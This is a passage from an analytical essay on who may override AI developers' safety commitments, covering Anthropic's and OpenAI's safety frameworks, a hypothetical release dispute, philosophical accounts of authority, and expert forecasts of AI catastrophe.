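# Who may override an AI developer's safety commitments when stakeholders disagree

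## What an AI safety commitment is and what it means to override one

An AI safety commitment is a developer's promise to test, restrict, delay or withhold an AI model under given conditions. The promises that matter most come from frontier AI developers such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, which train the most capable general-purpose models. These companies began making the promises voluntarily and still mostly write, interpret and revise them themselves, although legislators have started to give some of them legal force.

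Many people have an interest in such a promise. The safety team tests the model, and the managers want to sell it. Directors, shareholders and employees have money or careers at stake. Customers, some of them governments, want the model's abilities. Regulators are responsible for public safety, and the general public could benefit from the model but also be harmed by it. These stakeholders can disagree about what a commitment requires or whether the company should keep it. One way to end the disagreement is an override, in which a body other than the one first responsible makes a decision that replaces what the commitment, or the developer's reading of it, would require.

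### What a safety framework contains

Developers publish their safety commitments in safety frameworks, such as Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The terms differ, but the main parts are capability thresholds, required safeguards and decision rules.

A capability threshold is a level of ability, fixed in advance, at which a model becomes dangerous enough to need stronger protection. In OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model reaches the "High" threshold in biology and chemistry once it can meaningfully help a novice create a known biological or chemical threat, compared with what the novice could do with 2021 tools. It reaches "Critical" if, for instance, it can enable an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat. OpenAI reserves these thresholds for severe harm, which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people,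 or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars.

The required safeguard is the protection a model above the threshold must have. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) grouped safeguards into graded standards called AI Safety Levels. A model that could significantly help people with an undergraduate's technical background make and use biological weapons had to meet the third level, ASL-3. This level required defences robust to persistent attempts at misuse, and security that could keep criminals and most other attackers from stealing the model's weights. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who has them can run it.

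The decision rule connects the threshold to the safeguard. OpenAI commits not to deploy a High model until its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and to halt further development of a Critical one until it has specified safeguards fit for that level. A rule also has to cover cases where the developer is unsure whether a model has crossed the threshold. Anthropic's 2025 policy required it to treat a model as over the threshold whenever it could not show that the model was safely under it. OpenAI reported such doubt on August 7 in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), saying it could not rule out Critical abilities in Astra, a model it had yet to release.

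How much a framework binds a developer depends on how precisely the developer states these parts. AI Lab Watch's *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* prefers the structure of the 2025 text to that of its predecessor, but objects that the passages on safeguards set no level of assurance, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". The objection has force because OpenAI attaches no number or test to "sufficiently", so two honest readers of the same evidence could reach opposite verdicts. Greater precision may be out of reach for now, though. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) concedes that the company cannot yet specify in much detail which evaluations will settle whether a model has passed a threshold.

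### Breaking, amending, using an exception, overriding

When people complain that a company has gone back on a safety promise, they may have any of four acts in mind.

A developer breaks a commitment when it acts against the text while the text is still in force. Anthropic (2026) admits some small breaches from its policy's first year in the version log on its website. For example, it finished one round of evaluations three days after a three-month deadline, and some of its tests left out basic techniques for drawing out a model's full ability. Anthropic judged the risk minimal. That is easy to believe of the three-day delay but harder to check for the weak tests, because a test that fails to draw out an ability doesn't measure how much it missed.

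Anthropic then amended its policy by lengthening the interval between evaluations to six months. A developer amends a commitment when it changes the text through its own procedure and follows the new text from then on. Anthropic issued nine versions of its policy between September 2023 and July 2026. An amendment is not a breach, even when it removes a sentence that an outsider relied on, but its timing affects how it should be judged. If a developer changes a rule the week before a release that the old rule forbade, it gains everything it would have gained from a breach, whereas a change made long before the rule would have constrained the developer may reflect something it learned.

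A developer that uses an exception does not change the commitment's text. It claims that the usual requirement does not apply because the conditions for an exception, already written into the text, have been met. If they have not been met, the developer has broken its commitment, even if it calls the act an exception.

An override requires a second body that replaces someone else's decision with its own, as when a board reverses the chief executive, a regulator forbids a release, or a government compels one. The wording of the commitment may stay the same. Judging an override therefore means asking whether the second body had any right to decide, as well as whether the company kept its word or followed its procedure.

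### The 2026 rewrite of Anthropic's policy

Anthropic's largest amendment took effect on February 24, 2026. Until then, the company had promised that if a model lacked the ASL-3 security it needed, it would pause training of equally or more capable models until that security was in place. If interim measures were not enough, it would withdraw a deployed model that had inadequate safeguards, and delete the weights if the problem was theft. Anthropic now says it made this promise regardless of whether other developers would do the same.

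Anthropic gave up the pledge because, it argued, the danger AI poses to society depends on what all the leading developers do. If one paused to build safeguards while the others kept training and releasing models without strong protections, the least careful companies would set the pace, and the company that paused would lose its ability to do safety research and bring the public the benefits of AI. A lone pause could therefore leave the world less safe than no pause. Anthropic now separates what it plans to do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and it writes that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally" about the industry-wide measures.

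Anthropic has kept part of the old pledge, but with conditions. If it has or is about to have a model that crosses its threshold for automated AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon match it, the company will delay development and deployment until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is under control. This commitment ends once Anthropic no longer believes it has a significant lead. In April 2026 the company also clarified that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit, without promising to do so.

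The amendment's effect became visible on November 10, when Anthropic stated in a securities filing (reported in Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, 2026) that it had met the automated-research threshold, which concerns AI doubling the pace of AI progress. At a similar threshold in the 2025 policy, Anthropic required itself to have, at minimum, security that could stop theft by states. In the 2026 policy, it recommends comparably strong security for the industry as a whole. Its plan for itself consists of ambitious security research, comprehensive logging of AI development, systematic tests of how its models behave, better internal attacks on its own safeguards, and published reports open to outside review.

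The main criticism of the rewrite is that a safety promise matters most when it is hard to keep, and the new text releases Anthropic at exactly that point. A binding promise does more good in a close race, where companies are under pressure to cut corners, than when a company has a comfortable lead and can wait. Any rival can use the same reasoning, and if every developer waits for the others to hold back first, none of them will. Conditional promises could solve this if developers could see one another's safeguards, but Anthropic admits that in many cases it will not have enough information to tell whether the conditions hold. It also dropped the pledge based on a forecast, since it acknowledges that the situation it fears "has not yet arisen".

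The collective-action argument looks sound against a long pause by one company among several, but it is weaker against a short one. At the end of November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had put off training its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment, as Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Amodei called the delay substantial in an industry where the leading American companies are often only a few months apart. That closeness also makes the conditional duty to delay unlikely to apply, since Anthropic could hardly have clear evidence that no rival will soon catch up. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, still rejects stopping or pausing AI development as "both infeasible and undesirable", but argues that developers should slow down. So a single company judged that it could delay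 training by six weeks without waiting for its rivals to do the same. But its policy no longer included the pledge to pause, so nobody could have accused Anthropic of breaking that pledge if it had trained the model on schedule.

### Marginal-risk clauses

OpenAI kept its commitment but added an exception in Section 4.3 of the Preparedness Framework. The exception is a marginal-risk clause, which lets a developer judge a model by the risk it adds to what rivals' models already pose. The reasoning is that refusing to help a would-be attacker prevents little harm if they can get the same help from another company's unprotected model.

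The clause comes into play when another developer builds or releases a system of High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first be able to "rigorously confirm that such a scenario has occurred". It may then adjust the safeguards it requires in that area, but only on these conditions:

- OpenAI must assess that the change "does not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm".
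- It must make the change in the open: "we publicly acknowledge that we are making the adjustment".
- To avoid a race to the bottom, it undertakes that "we keep our safeguards at a level more protective than the other AI developer", and that it will "share information to validate this claim".

Outsiders can easily see whether OpenAI has made an announcement. The comparison with the rival is easy to pass if the rival has no safeguards, because almost any safeguard is then more protective. The main constraint is therefore the judgement about overall risk, which OpenAI makes itself. To use invented figures, if the yearly chance of a major attack were 10% and five developers each added one percentage point by relaxing their safeguards, the chance would rise to 15%, yet each developer could call its own share small against the baseline.

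Under OpenAI's ordinary procedure, internal reviewers must also consider the baseline risk from other companies' models when they judge whether a model's safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI attaches none of the conditions in section 4.3 to this step, so it could justify a release partly on marginal risk without invoking the exception.

If Anthropic finds the industry-wide risk high and justifies going ahead partly by comparing itself with its rivals, it requires itself to disclose the comparison, explain how much weight it gave it, describe the benefits of going ahead, and report what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. If the comparison plays a major role, the company's board and trustees must also approve the risk report.

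Both texts could soon change. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy took effect on July 8, 2026, and Zinner still cited it as current in mid-November. Amodei has since written that he hopes to formalise the company's newer steps. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework dates from April 15, 2025. In a separate document on its legal duties, published in May, OpenAI (2026) called the framework "the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks. But the company was rewriting the framework by August 18, according to Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026). The posts listed under OpenAI's *Safety* heading from October 7 to November 9 include no new version. The Japanese outlet 日本時事新聞 (2026) reported in *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* that OpenAI published safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment on November 18.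 It is unclear whether these safeguards replace any part of the framework.

### Relaxing and tightening overrides

A relaxing override allows something the commitment rules out, as when a board orders the release of a model whose safeguards fall short of the promised standard. A tightening override adds a restriction the commitment doesn't contain, as when a regulator blocks a model that has passed every test the developer promised to run. A developer that chooses to be stricter than it promised, as Anthropic did with its six-week delay, is not overriding its commitment.

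Whether an action tightens or loosens a commitment depends on what the commitment requires, not on what the company wants. If managers try to release a model in breach of a promise and the board stops them, the board has enforced the commitment. Enforcing is harder to distinguish from tightening when the managers sincerely believe they have met the promise. A regulator that disagrees and blocks the release is tightening the developer's reading of the text, though it may well believe it is holding the company to its word.

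A body can lift a mistaken block on a model a month later, but it may be unable to reverse a mistaken release, because nobody can recall model weights once the developer has published them or a thief has copied them. A month's delay still does harm, for instance to patients waiting on research that the model would have sped up, and on Anthropic's argument it may also let a less careful rival take the lead. This difference in reversibility is a reason, though not a conclusive one, to demand more of a body that relaxes a commitment than of one that tightens it. Some bodies can only tighten commitments, because they hold a veto, which is the power to stop an action without the power to order a different one.

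### The release case

The release case is an invented dispute. A developer has promised not to release any model above a stated capability level until it has shown that the model's safeguards work. It has now built a model that everyone agrees is above that level. The safety team finds the evidence for the safeguards insufficient. The chief executive has read the same evidence and thinks the risk is acceptable. In a poll, 60% of respondents want the release. The regulator has not ruled.

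This dispute is partly about facts: how often the safeguards fail, what a determined attacker could do when they fail, and how soon a rival will release something similar. The safety team has found that it cannot tell whether the safeguards fail, and further testing might change minds on either side. But testing does not always settle such disputes. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, examined whether AI had already doubled Anthropic's pace of progress by July 2026. In METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), the reviewers agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its July models was low, but thought it plausible that Anthropic had crossed its threshold by then. Zinner reports that, by METR's calculation, Anthropic's private figures implied a speed-up by a factor of 1.97, against a threshold of 2. Most of the researchers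 involved, at both organisations, leaned towards thinking that Anthropic had not crossed it.

The parties also disagree about how much risk is acceptable, which no test can settle. Suppose the safety team and the chief executive both estimate a one in 10,000 chance of a disaster that kills 10,000 people, an expected toll of one death. The chief executive may weigh that against the lives that faster medical research would save and conclude that the risk is worth taking. The head of the safety team may answer that a company should never expose strangers to a catastrophe of that size, however unlikely it is. The poll is relevant to this disagreement if the respondents understood the risk they were accepting, but it provides almost no evidence about whether the safeguards work.

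The meaning of the promise can also be disputed. The developer promised to show that the safeguards work, but did not say to whom or how conclusively. A month of attacks by its own staff might be enough, or the promise might require a review by outsiders. Real frameworks leave similar gaps. Anthropic's automated-research threshold applies when the company will "observe or expect" a doubling in the pace of progress. In November 2026, the company found that the threshold had been met, based on what it expected of future models, not on what it had observed in current ones. A reader who gave less weight to "expect" could have reached the opposite conclusion about the company that same day.

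Finally, the parties disagree about who decides, and the answer affects what kind of act the company has committed. If the chief executive releases the model while conceding that nobody has shown the safeguards to work, the company breaks its promise. If the directors delete the promise first, they have amended it. If a rival has released a similar model without safeguards and the promise contains a marginal-risk clause, the company may be able to use that exception. If the chief executive insists that the evidence is good enough, she has carried out a relaxing override if the promise left that finding to the safety team, but has only rejected advice if it left the finding to her. The regulator's silence does not settle the matter, because it could mean that the regulator consents, lacks jurisdiction or has not read the file. While that silence lasts, the chief executive is the only one of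 the four parties who can put the model on sale.

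## What gives a body the right to decide for others

In the release case, the chief executive can put the model on sale because she controls the company, but that control may not give her the right to do so. Political philosophers have long studied this difference between power and right in governments, and many of their distinctions also apply to companies, regulators and safety teams.

### Power, advice and two kinds of authority

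Power over people is the ability to change their situation when they cannot do the same in return. In *Automatic Authorities*, Lazar (2024) counts effects on people's interests, their options, and their beliefs and desires. He measures power by how strongly it affects each person, how much of their life it covers and how many people it reaches. A small effect on each of very many people can therefore amount to a lot of power. For example, a developer that releases a risky model might very slightly raise everyone's chance of dying in an epidemic.

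An adviser tells you what you should do and leaves you to consider it, whereas someone with authority can tell you to do it. McBride draws on this contrast in discussing the philosopher Stephen Darwall. Hershovitz (2003) similarly compares requests with orders in *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority*. Someone who asks for help with the groceries expects you to weigh the request against whatever else you have to do, but a mother who orders her son to wash the dishes means the order to settle the question.

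People have epistemic authority on a question when they know more about it than others do, as a meteorologist does about tomorrow's rain, which gives others a reason to believe them. Legitimate authority is the right to make decisions that others have a duty to accept, so it gives them a reason to act. A body has what philosophers call de facto authority when most people obey it because many of them think it has the right to rule, whether or not it does.

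A body can have any one of these without the others. If the company promised to let the safety team decide whether the safeguards work, a chief executive who released the model regardless of the team's finding would be using power without authority, as would a thief who released copied weights. The safety team has epistemic authority on the safeguards, but its finding is binding only if the promise or the company's rules make it so. A columnist who urges a release without having seen the test results is only giving advice. The regulator might have legitimate authority but little expertise or power, if a fairly elected legislature gave it the right to rule on releases but no engineers to review the file and no penalty large enough to stop a sale.

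The poll's 60% in favour might mean that people trust the company to decide, but Stone and Mittelstadt warn in *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024) against treating public belief that a body is legitimate as proof that it is. People thought well of Volkswagen, Wells Fargo and Enron until their misconduct came out.

### Joseph Raz's account

Joseph Raz's *The Morality of Freedom* (1986) contains the best-known attempt to explain how anyone could have a duty to obey. Raz was answering Robert Paul Wolff, an anarchist philosopher who held that people must always act on their own moral judgement, which rules out doing something just because an authority commands it. Raz replied that people who insist on their own judgement sometimes act worse as a result. He called his account the service conception because it holds that an authority's job is to help its subjects do what they already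 have reason to do.

Under the normal justification thesis, as quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004), the usual test for authority is whether the subject "is likely better to comply with reasons which apply to him" by treating the directives as binding than by following those reasons directly. Hershovitz illustrates this with doctors. A patient who knows no medicine will choose better drugs by following a doctor's orders, so the doctor has authority over him on that subject. A sick doctor may know slightly more about her illness than her colleague, yet still do better by obeying the colleague, because fear distorts her judgement.

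The chief executive is in much the same position as the sick doctor. She may understand the test results as well as the safety team does, but her company loses revenue every week it holds the model back. If that biases her reading of the evidence, she would do better to treat the team's finding as binding. The team has biases too. Its members may own shares, or they may expect more blame for a disaster than for a delay. Applying the thesis therefore requires comparing how often each party has been right, and there is very little record of that on catastrophic risks.

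A regulator will usually know less about the model than either of them, but it can still pass the test by coordinating what developers do. Drivers, for example, all need to keep to the same side of the road, but it doesn't matter which. A body that can enforce a choice has authority over them even if it knows nothing special about roads. A race between AI developers is harder to settle, because a developer may gain by releasing early while its rivals wait, whereas no driver gains by switching sides once the others have settled. A regulator's order therefore helps only if the regulator can enforce it on every developer. If it can, the order removes Anthropic's main reason for dropping its pledge, the fear of pausing alone.

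This kind of authority covers only some subjects and some people. The safety team could have it on whether the safeguards work but not on how many lives faster medical research would save. Raz accepted that even governments' authority is limited in this way, and doubted that any state has as much authority as it claims.

The dependence thesis holds that an authority should base its directives on reasons that already apply to the people it directs. These need not be reasons of self-interest. Taxpayers, for example, already have reason to contribute their share to the common good, and a fair tax law helps them do it. A developer likewise already has reason not to endanger strangers, so a regulator that blocks a dangerous model is acting on the developer's own reasons, even though the decision costs the developer money. A regulator that blocked the model to punish the company for its politics,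 or to help a competitor, would violate the thesis. So would a safety team that called the evidence insufficient in order to get a bigger budget.

Under the pre-emption thesis, a directive is a reason that "is not to be added to all other relevant reasons" but replaces some of them. The authority has already weighed those reasons, so a subject who weighs them again alongside the directive counts them twice. If the chief executive weighs the team's finding together with revenue, rivals and her own view of the tests, she is treating it as advice. If the finding is binding, she must not act on her own view of the tests, though she may still think about it, argue with the team and ask for another round of testing. The finding replaces her opinion on whether the safeguards work, but not her opinion on whether the company should have made the promise, and she remains free to propose an amendment.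 A regulator's order to block the release would replace more, including her judgement that the benefits outweigh the danger, if the law gave the regulator authority over that question.

Critics object that ignoring the facts of a particular case cannot be rational. To know whether an order is mistaken enough to disobey, you have to do the reasoning that the order was meant to replace. Raz answers that people should look only for clear mistakes and otherwise comply. This works fairly well in the release case. If the safety team ran its tests on the wrong version of the model, the chief executive can see the error without redoing the analysis. If the team read an ambiguous result more cautiously than she would have, she should accept the finding. But a chief executive under commercial pressure will think she has found a clear mistake more often than she has, so someone else has to judge whether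 she is right.

Raz adds two limits. First, deciding for oneself sometimes matters more than deciding well, as when someone chooses a present for a parent. A person can invoke this limit for decisions about her own life, but a company can hardly invoke it for decisions that risk strangers' deaths. Second, subjects must be able to form reliable beliefs about whether the authority is legitimate. Placani treats this condition as a weak point in the account in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*. The condition is demanding for AI developers because a safety team might be excellent, but people outside the company who cannot see its tests have no way of knowing that, and so have little reason to treat its approval as settling anything.

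### Better decisions without a right to command

The main objection to Raz is that a body can improve our decisions and still have no right to command us. Darwall's example is a financial adviser whose client would make more money by following all her instructions. The client would be foolish to ignore her, but he does not owe her obedience, and she cannot demand it. Stone and Mittelstadt similarly argue that if your friend is bad with money, your better record as an investor does not entitle you to manage his accounts. David Estlund's objection to rule by experts starts from the same distinction between knowing better and having the right to command.

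Suppose, similarly, that a rival company's safety team has the best record in the industry, and that the developer in the release case would make fewer dangerous mistakes by obeying it. Under the normal justification thesis, that team seems to have authority over the developer, but almost nobody would accept that it has the right to forbid the release.

Raz has two replies to the adviser example. The first is that clients are free not to pursue wealth, so the adviser is only telling them what to do if they want it. This reply does not help with the rival's safety team, because a developer is not free to stop caring whether it kills people. The second is that someone can have a duty to follow a person's directives even if that person has no right to demand obedience. On this view, the developer would act wrongly by ignoring the better team, but it would not wrong the team. Darwall (2011),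 in *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption*, answers that Raz has offered reasons of the wrong kind. For Darwall, to have a duty is to be answerable to someone for meeting it. I think the two positions differ less here than in the adviser example, since both allow that the developer has a duty of care.

They still differ over who can hold the developer to it. Darwall's view fits the case better because the people the developer endangered could demand an explanation, while the rival's team would gain no power to give orders.

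If knowledge does not give a body the right to command, something else must. In *The Problem of Authority*, Raz concedes that his account may seem to leave out a bond between rulers and ruled, and he considers whether consent or membership of a community could provide it.

Consent is a good basis for authority inside a company. By promising to abide by its safety team's finding, a developer takes on a duty to do so and gives the team authority over that question. Employees likewise accept their managers' authority when they take the job, but only within limits. A manager's instruction can override an employee's view that another method would be more efficient, but not an objection that the work is dangerous or immoral. So a chief executive's authority to assign the safety team's tasks does not include the right to order it to approve the safeguards.

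Consent mostly fails to give a body the right to decide for people outside the company. Stone and Mittelstadt require consent to be informed and voluntary, and conclude that it can at best legitimate automated systems whose decisions matter little. Silence doesn't count as consent either. David Hume compared people who stay in the country of their birth to a man carried aboard a ship against his will, who does not consent to the captain's rule just by not jumping into the sea. A person at risk from an engineered pathogen has even less choice, because refusing to use the model gives no protection from those who misuse it. But requiring everyone at risk to agree would let one person block a model even if its safeguards worked perfectly.

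Hershovitz looks to fair procedure instead. He objects that Raz's test covers the content of directives but not how an authority arrives at them. Citizens mind when a government decides behind closed doors, even if it decides well, whereas patients do not care whether their doctor read the literature or asked a colleague. One reason is that moral experts are much harder to identify than medical ones. The release case raises both technical and moral questions, so knowing how often the safeguards fail gives the safety team no special claim to decide how much danger strangers should bear.

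Proceduralism is the view that a decision is legitimate because of how it was made, not because it is correct. Its proponents have to explain why the losers should comply, and a fair process is little reassurance when it leads to an irreversible mistake. Legitimacy on this view also depends on who takes part. A board could give every executive a fair hearing and still hear from nobody outside the company who would bear the risk.

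According to arguments from political equality, those who lose a decision in which everyone had an equal say should accept it, because defying it would claim more than an equal share of control. This reasoning does not apply to the poll, because its respondents were not making a decision and did not have an equal opportunity to deliberate about one.

### What power is for, how it is used and who holds it

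To judge whether power is justified, Lazar asks what people use it for, how they use it and who uses it. He argues that good ends may outweigh the objections to one party's power over another, but cannot fully answer them unless the right people also exercise the power in the right way. These questions apply directly to a private company that sets a level of risk for people who never agreed to it.

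The company may have a good case about what the power is for. If the model would speed up medical research and the danger is small, releasing it could prevent more deaths than it causes. Capability thresholds and safeguards mainly address this question of purpose.

Lazar says those who hold power should treat people consistently, give understandable reasons, let people contest decisions, and face review that can remove those who persistently abuse their power. He does not think every use of power must meet all of these standards. A published safety framework partly meets them, because outsiders can compare the company's conduct with its rule. But the company still controls the rule, and OpenAI's marginal-risk clause, for example, gives no hearing to the people exposed to the risk.

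The company's case is weakest on whether it has the right to decide. During the COVID-19 pandemic, Apple and Google built the phone technology that contact-tracing apps depended on, and chose a design that protected privacy but could not feed into manual tracing. Lazar argues that even if they struck the right balance, the decision belonged to the health authorities of democratic countries. The companies had chosen the more cautious option for privacy, so caution alone does not give a company the right to decide. An AI developer that withholds a medically useful model is also making a choice for other people.

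A company could answer that the law already authorises it to sell its product. Stone and Mittelstadt accept this for established powers, such as hiring and firing under employment law, but hold that a new power over people needs fresh authorisation. The company's answer is therefore strong where legislators have considered the danger and set terms for the release, but weak where they have not addressed it.

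A body without the right to decide may still have good reason to act. Stone and Mittelstadt give the example of apartheid South Africa, whose government was illegitimate but could permissibly enforce the law against murder. Similarly, a developer with no right to set the public's level of risk may still be right to hold back a dangerous model until an authorised body takes up the question. The developer could use the same argument to justify a release only if waiting would cause serious harm, and lost revenue would not count as serious harm.

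### Four criteria for judging a body's claim

These arguments yield four criteria for comparing the bodies that might override a safety commitment.

- Knowledge is whether the body understands the model and its dangers better than the party it would overrule, and whether it can see the evidence. It counts most on factual questions.
- Independence is whether the body can reach a finding without gaining or losing by the answer, and whether an interested party can dismiss its members, cut its budget or withhold information from it.
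- Accountability to those affected is whether the people who would bear the consequences can learn the body's reasons, contest its decision and remove the decision-makers. It also covers where the body got its power, since a body that answers only to shareholders has no mandate from anyone else.
- The practical ability to enforce is whether the body can make its decision stick, against the developer and, where a race is the problem, against the developer's rivals.

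The criteria can conflict. Company staff know the model best but depend on the company for their salaries, and a regulator protected from political pressure may also be hard for the public to remove. How much each criterion matters depends on the override. Relaxing a commitment exposes outsiders to a danger that the company promised to spare them, so accountability matters more there than when a body stops a release because the tests were poor. Enforcement differs from the other three criteria because the power to enforce a decision does not by itself give a body the right to make it, since even a thief who copied the model's weights would have that power.

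## The case for letting experts decide

Many people's first answer to the release case is that whoever best understands the danger should decide. Political philosophers use the word epistocracy for rule in which political power depends on knowledge or competence. Applied to AI, the argument for it runs:

1. Some people judge catastrophic AI risk much better than others.
2. Everyone else can identify these people.
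3. When the stakes are high, better judgement justifies the power to decide.
4. Therefore, these people should decide.

The conclusion follows from the premises, so a critic has to reject at least one of them. The general version that Lippert-Rasmussen discusses in *Estlund on Epistocracy* (2012) also assumes that political questions have true answers. Many democrats deny this, or hold that knowledge of the answers is evenly spread. Neither reply is strong against the safety team in the release case, because whether a safeguard stops an attacker is a question of fact, and a tester who has spent a month attacking it knows more about it than someone answering a poll. The argument is easier to challenge when it is applied to forecasting catastrophes rather than testing safeguards, and when it infers a right to decide from greater knowledge.

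### Plato, Mill and Brennan

In the *Republic*, Plato compares a democratic city to a ship whose owner is strong but rather deaf, short-sighted and ignorant of seamanship. The sailors fight over the helm, although none of them has learned to navigate, and they call the one man who has studied the stars a useless stargazer. Plato wanted philosophers to rule after decades of training. His comparison works best when everyone agrees on the destination, because a navigator can be skilled without knowing which port the passengers should want to reach.

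In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), John Stuart Mill proposed a vote for most adults and extra votes for the educated. In an earlier pamphlet he had suggested one vote for an unskilled labourer, two for a skilled one, and five or six for a doctor or lawyer. But he insisted that the educated should never be able to outvote everyone else combined, because they would then pass laws for the benefit of their own class. In *Plural Voting for the Twenty-first Century*, Mulligan defends a modern version that weights votes by competence. On Mill's model, the safety team's opinion would carry extra weight in the release case, but the team could not outvote everyone else combined.

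Jason Brennan argues from the rights of the people subject to a decision. In *The Right to a Competent Electorate* (2011), he imagines juries that convict a defendant without listening to the evidence, or because of a conspiracy theory, or because he is a Muslim. The defendant has no duty to accept such a verdict, even if it happens to be correct. Brennan generalises this into the competence principle, which holds that it is unjust to take people's life, liberty or property by force, or to change their prospects significantly, if either the decision or the people who made it are incompetent or morally unreasonable. A good record on earlier cases does not excuse a jury's carelessness in a later one.

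Brennan argues that voters should have to pass an exam, as drivers do, because they impose serious decisions on people who cannot opt out. In *Against Democracy* (2016), he considers other designs, including a council whose members must pass a competence test and which can veto laws but not make them. An AI version of this council could block a release but not order one.

The competence principle refers to force, so it fits a regulator that bans a model better than a company that sells one. But Brennan defends it by arguing that nobody should expose others to undue risk through careless decisions, and that applies to companies too. A chief executive who released the model without reading the test results would wrong the public even if the safeguards worked, just as a regulator that blocked the model because of a rumour would wrong the developer.

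### How well experts judge AI risk

In the 1980s, the psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that eminent analysts of the cold war disagreed about how it was going and what would come next. This made him wonder what the word "expert" meant (Harford, 2026, *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*). He then collected forecasts from 284 experts and reported in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) that on average they barely beat chance and did worse than simple rules that extended past trends.

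Tetlock is now chief scientist of the Forecasting Research Institute, which regularly surveys AI experts. In May and June 2026, the institute asked them how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports the median answers below, except for the overall figures, which come from its *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

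| By the end of | If AI progresses slowly | Overall | If AI progresses rapidly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 0.3% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 5% | 10% |

Experts disagree a great deal more than these medians show. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that about half of the total variation in the same panel's forecasts came from differences between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, which *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) uses for comparison, the median probability of extinction or similarly permanent disempowerment was 5% but the mean was 16.2%, so a minority must have given very high figures. The institute also cites Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance of human extinction within the next few decades. This is more than ten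 times the figure its median expert gave for 2050, which was for a less severe outcome.

The answer also depends on which experts are surveyed and how a catastrophe is defined. In *Prioritizing risks from AI*, 272 experts put the chance of catastrophe within five years above 10% for each of 18 types of AI risk. The study defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilisation. If the 18 risks were independent and each exactly 10% likely, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. The institute's experts gave a 62% chance that AI would cause an event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion in damage by 2050. They also gave a one in four chance that such an event, if it happened at all, would happen by 2031, which implies a chance of roughly 15% by that year. These figures aren't strictly comparable,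 because the risks overlap and the definitions differ, but a regulator would get a very different picture of the risk from each panel.

When experts disagree, some of them may still be right, but it is hard to tell which because forecasts of catastrophe leave no track record to check. If no catastrophe happens by 2030, that will be consistent with both a 0.3% forecast and a 10% forecast.

Forecasts of AI progress can be checked sooner, and the experts have underestimated it. In late 2025, the institute asked its panel how well the best AI system would do on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a test of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14% accuracy in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The institute reported in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one set of problems soon after the survey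 closed, and concluded that its median expert was substantially underestimating progress. The test is small, though. A reader commented below the report that the set had 15 problems, that GPT-5.2 solved five, and that earlier models had collectively solved three.

In spring 2026, AI models had an 80% success rate on software tasks that take a skilled person 1.5 hours. The median expert surveyed expected that task length to reach 3.4 hours by the end of the year. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that on May 8, while the survey was still open, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model. Most of the growth that the median expert expected by December had already happened.

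The median expert thinks a catastrophe by 2050 is five times as likely with rapid AI progress as with slow progress. An expert who shares this view and has underestimated the speed of progress therefore has reason to raise her estimate of the danger.

The argument for expert rule requires only that experts be much better than everyone else, even if they aren't accurate. Experts did beat the public at predicting the speed of AI progress. Asked when AI would complete eight-hour tasks with 80% success, the median expert answered 2030 and the median member of the public 2037. But the institute's superforecasters, chosen for their past forecasting accuracy rather than their knowledge of AI, answered 2028. If the recent pace continues, the best forecasts on that question will have come from people without special knowledge of the field.

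The institute reports that in July 2026 a model matched superforecasters on its forecasting test. The institute also asked four leading models for the probability of an AI catastrophe by 2050, and their answers ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. If accurate forecasting alone gave someone the right to decide, an AI model might soon have the best claim to decide whether it should be released. Hardly anyone would accept that, which suggests that the right to decide requires more than accuracy.

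Some critics reject these forecasts altogether. *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy*, an essay first published in 2024, argues that an insurer can estimate the risk of a car accident from past accidents, whereas human extinction through AI has no comparable precedent. There is also no tested theory for calculating the risk, as there is for asteroids. The essay objects to using these numbers to justify public policy. It leaves room for companies to use them privately, and a developer that holds back its own model because of a rough estimate is not coercing anyone.

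The results of safeguard tests are much easier to check. If a tester reports breaking through a model's defences in 12 out of 200 attempts, someone else can repeat the attempts and see whether they get a similar result. In the release case, this is a reason to think the safety team knows better than the chief executive or the public whether the safeguards work, but it is little reason to think anyone knows much better than others how likely the model is to cause a catastrophe.

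### Finding the experts, and who pays them

Even if some people judge the danger much better than others, outsiders have to be able to recognise them. Credentials are not enough, because people with good credentials disagree along professional lines, so the choice of which profession counts as expert strongly influences the verdict. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Field (2025) asked 111 AI experts whether catastrophic risks from AI are generally overstated, on a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). Safety researchers averaged 1.57, academics 3.27 and industry staff 3.57.

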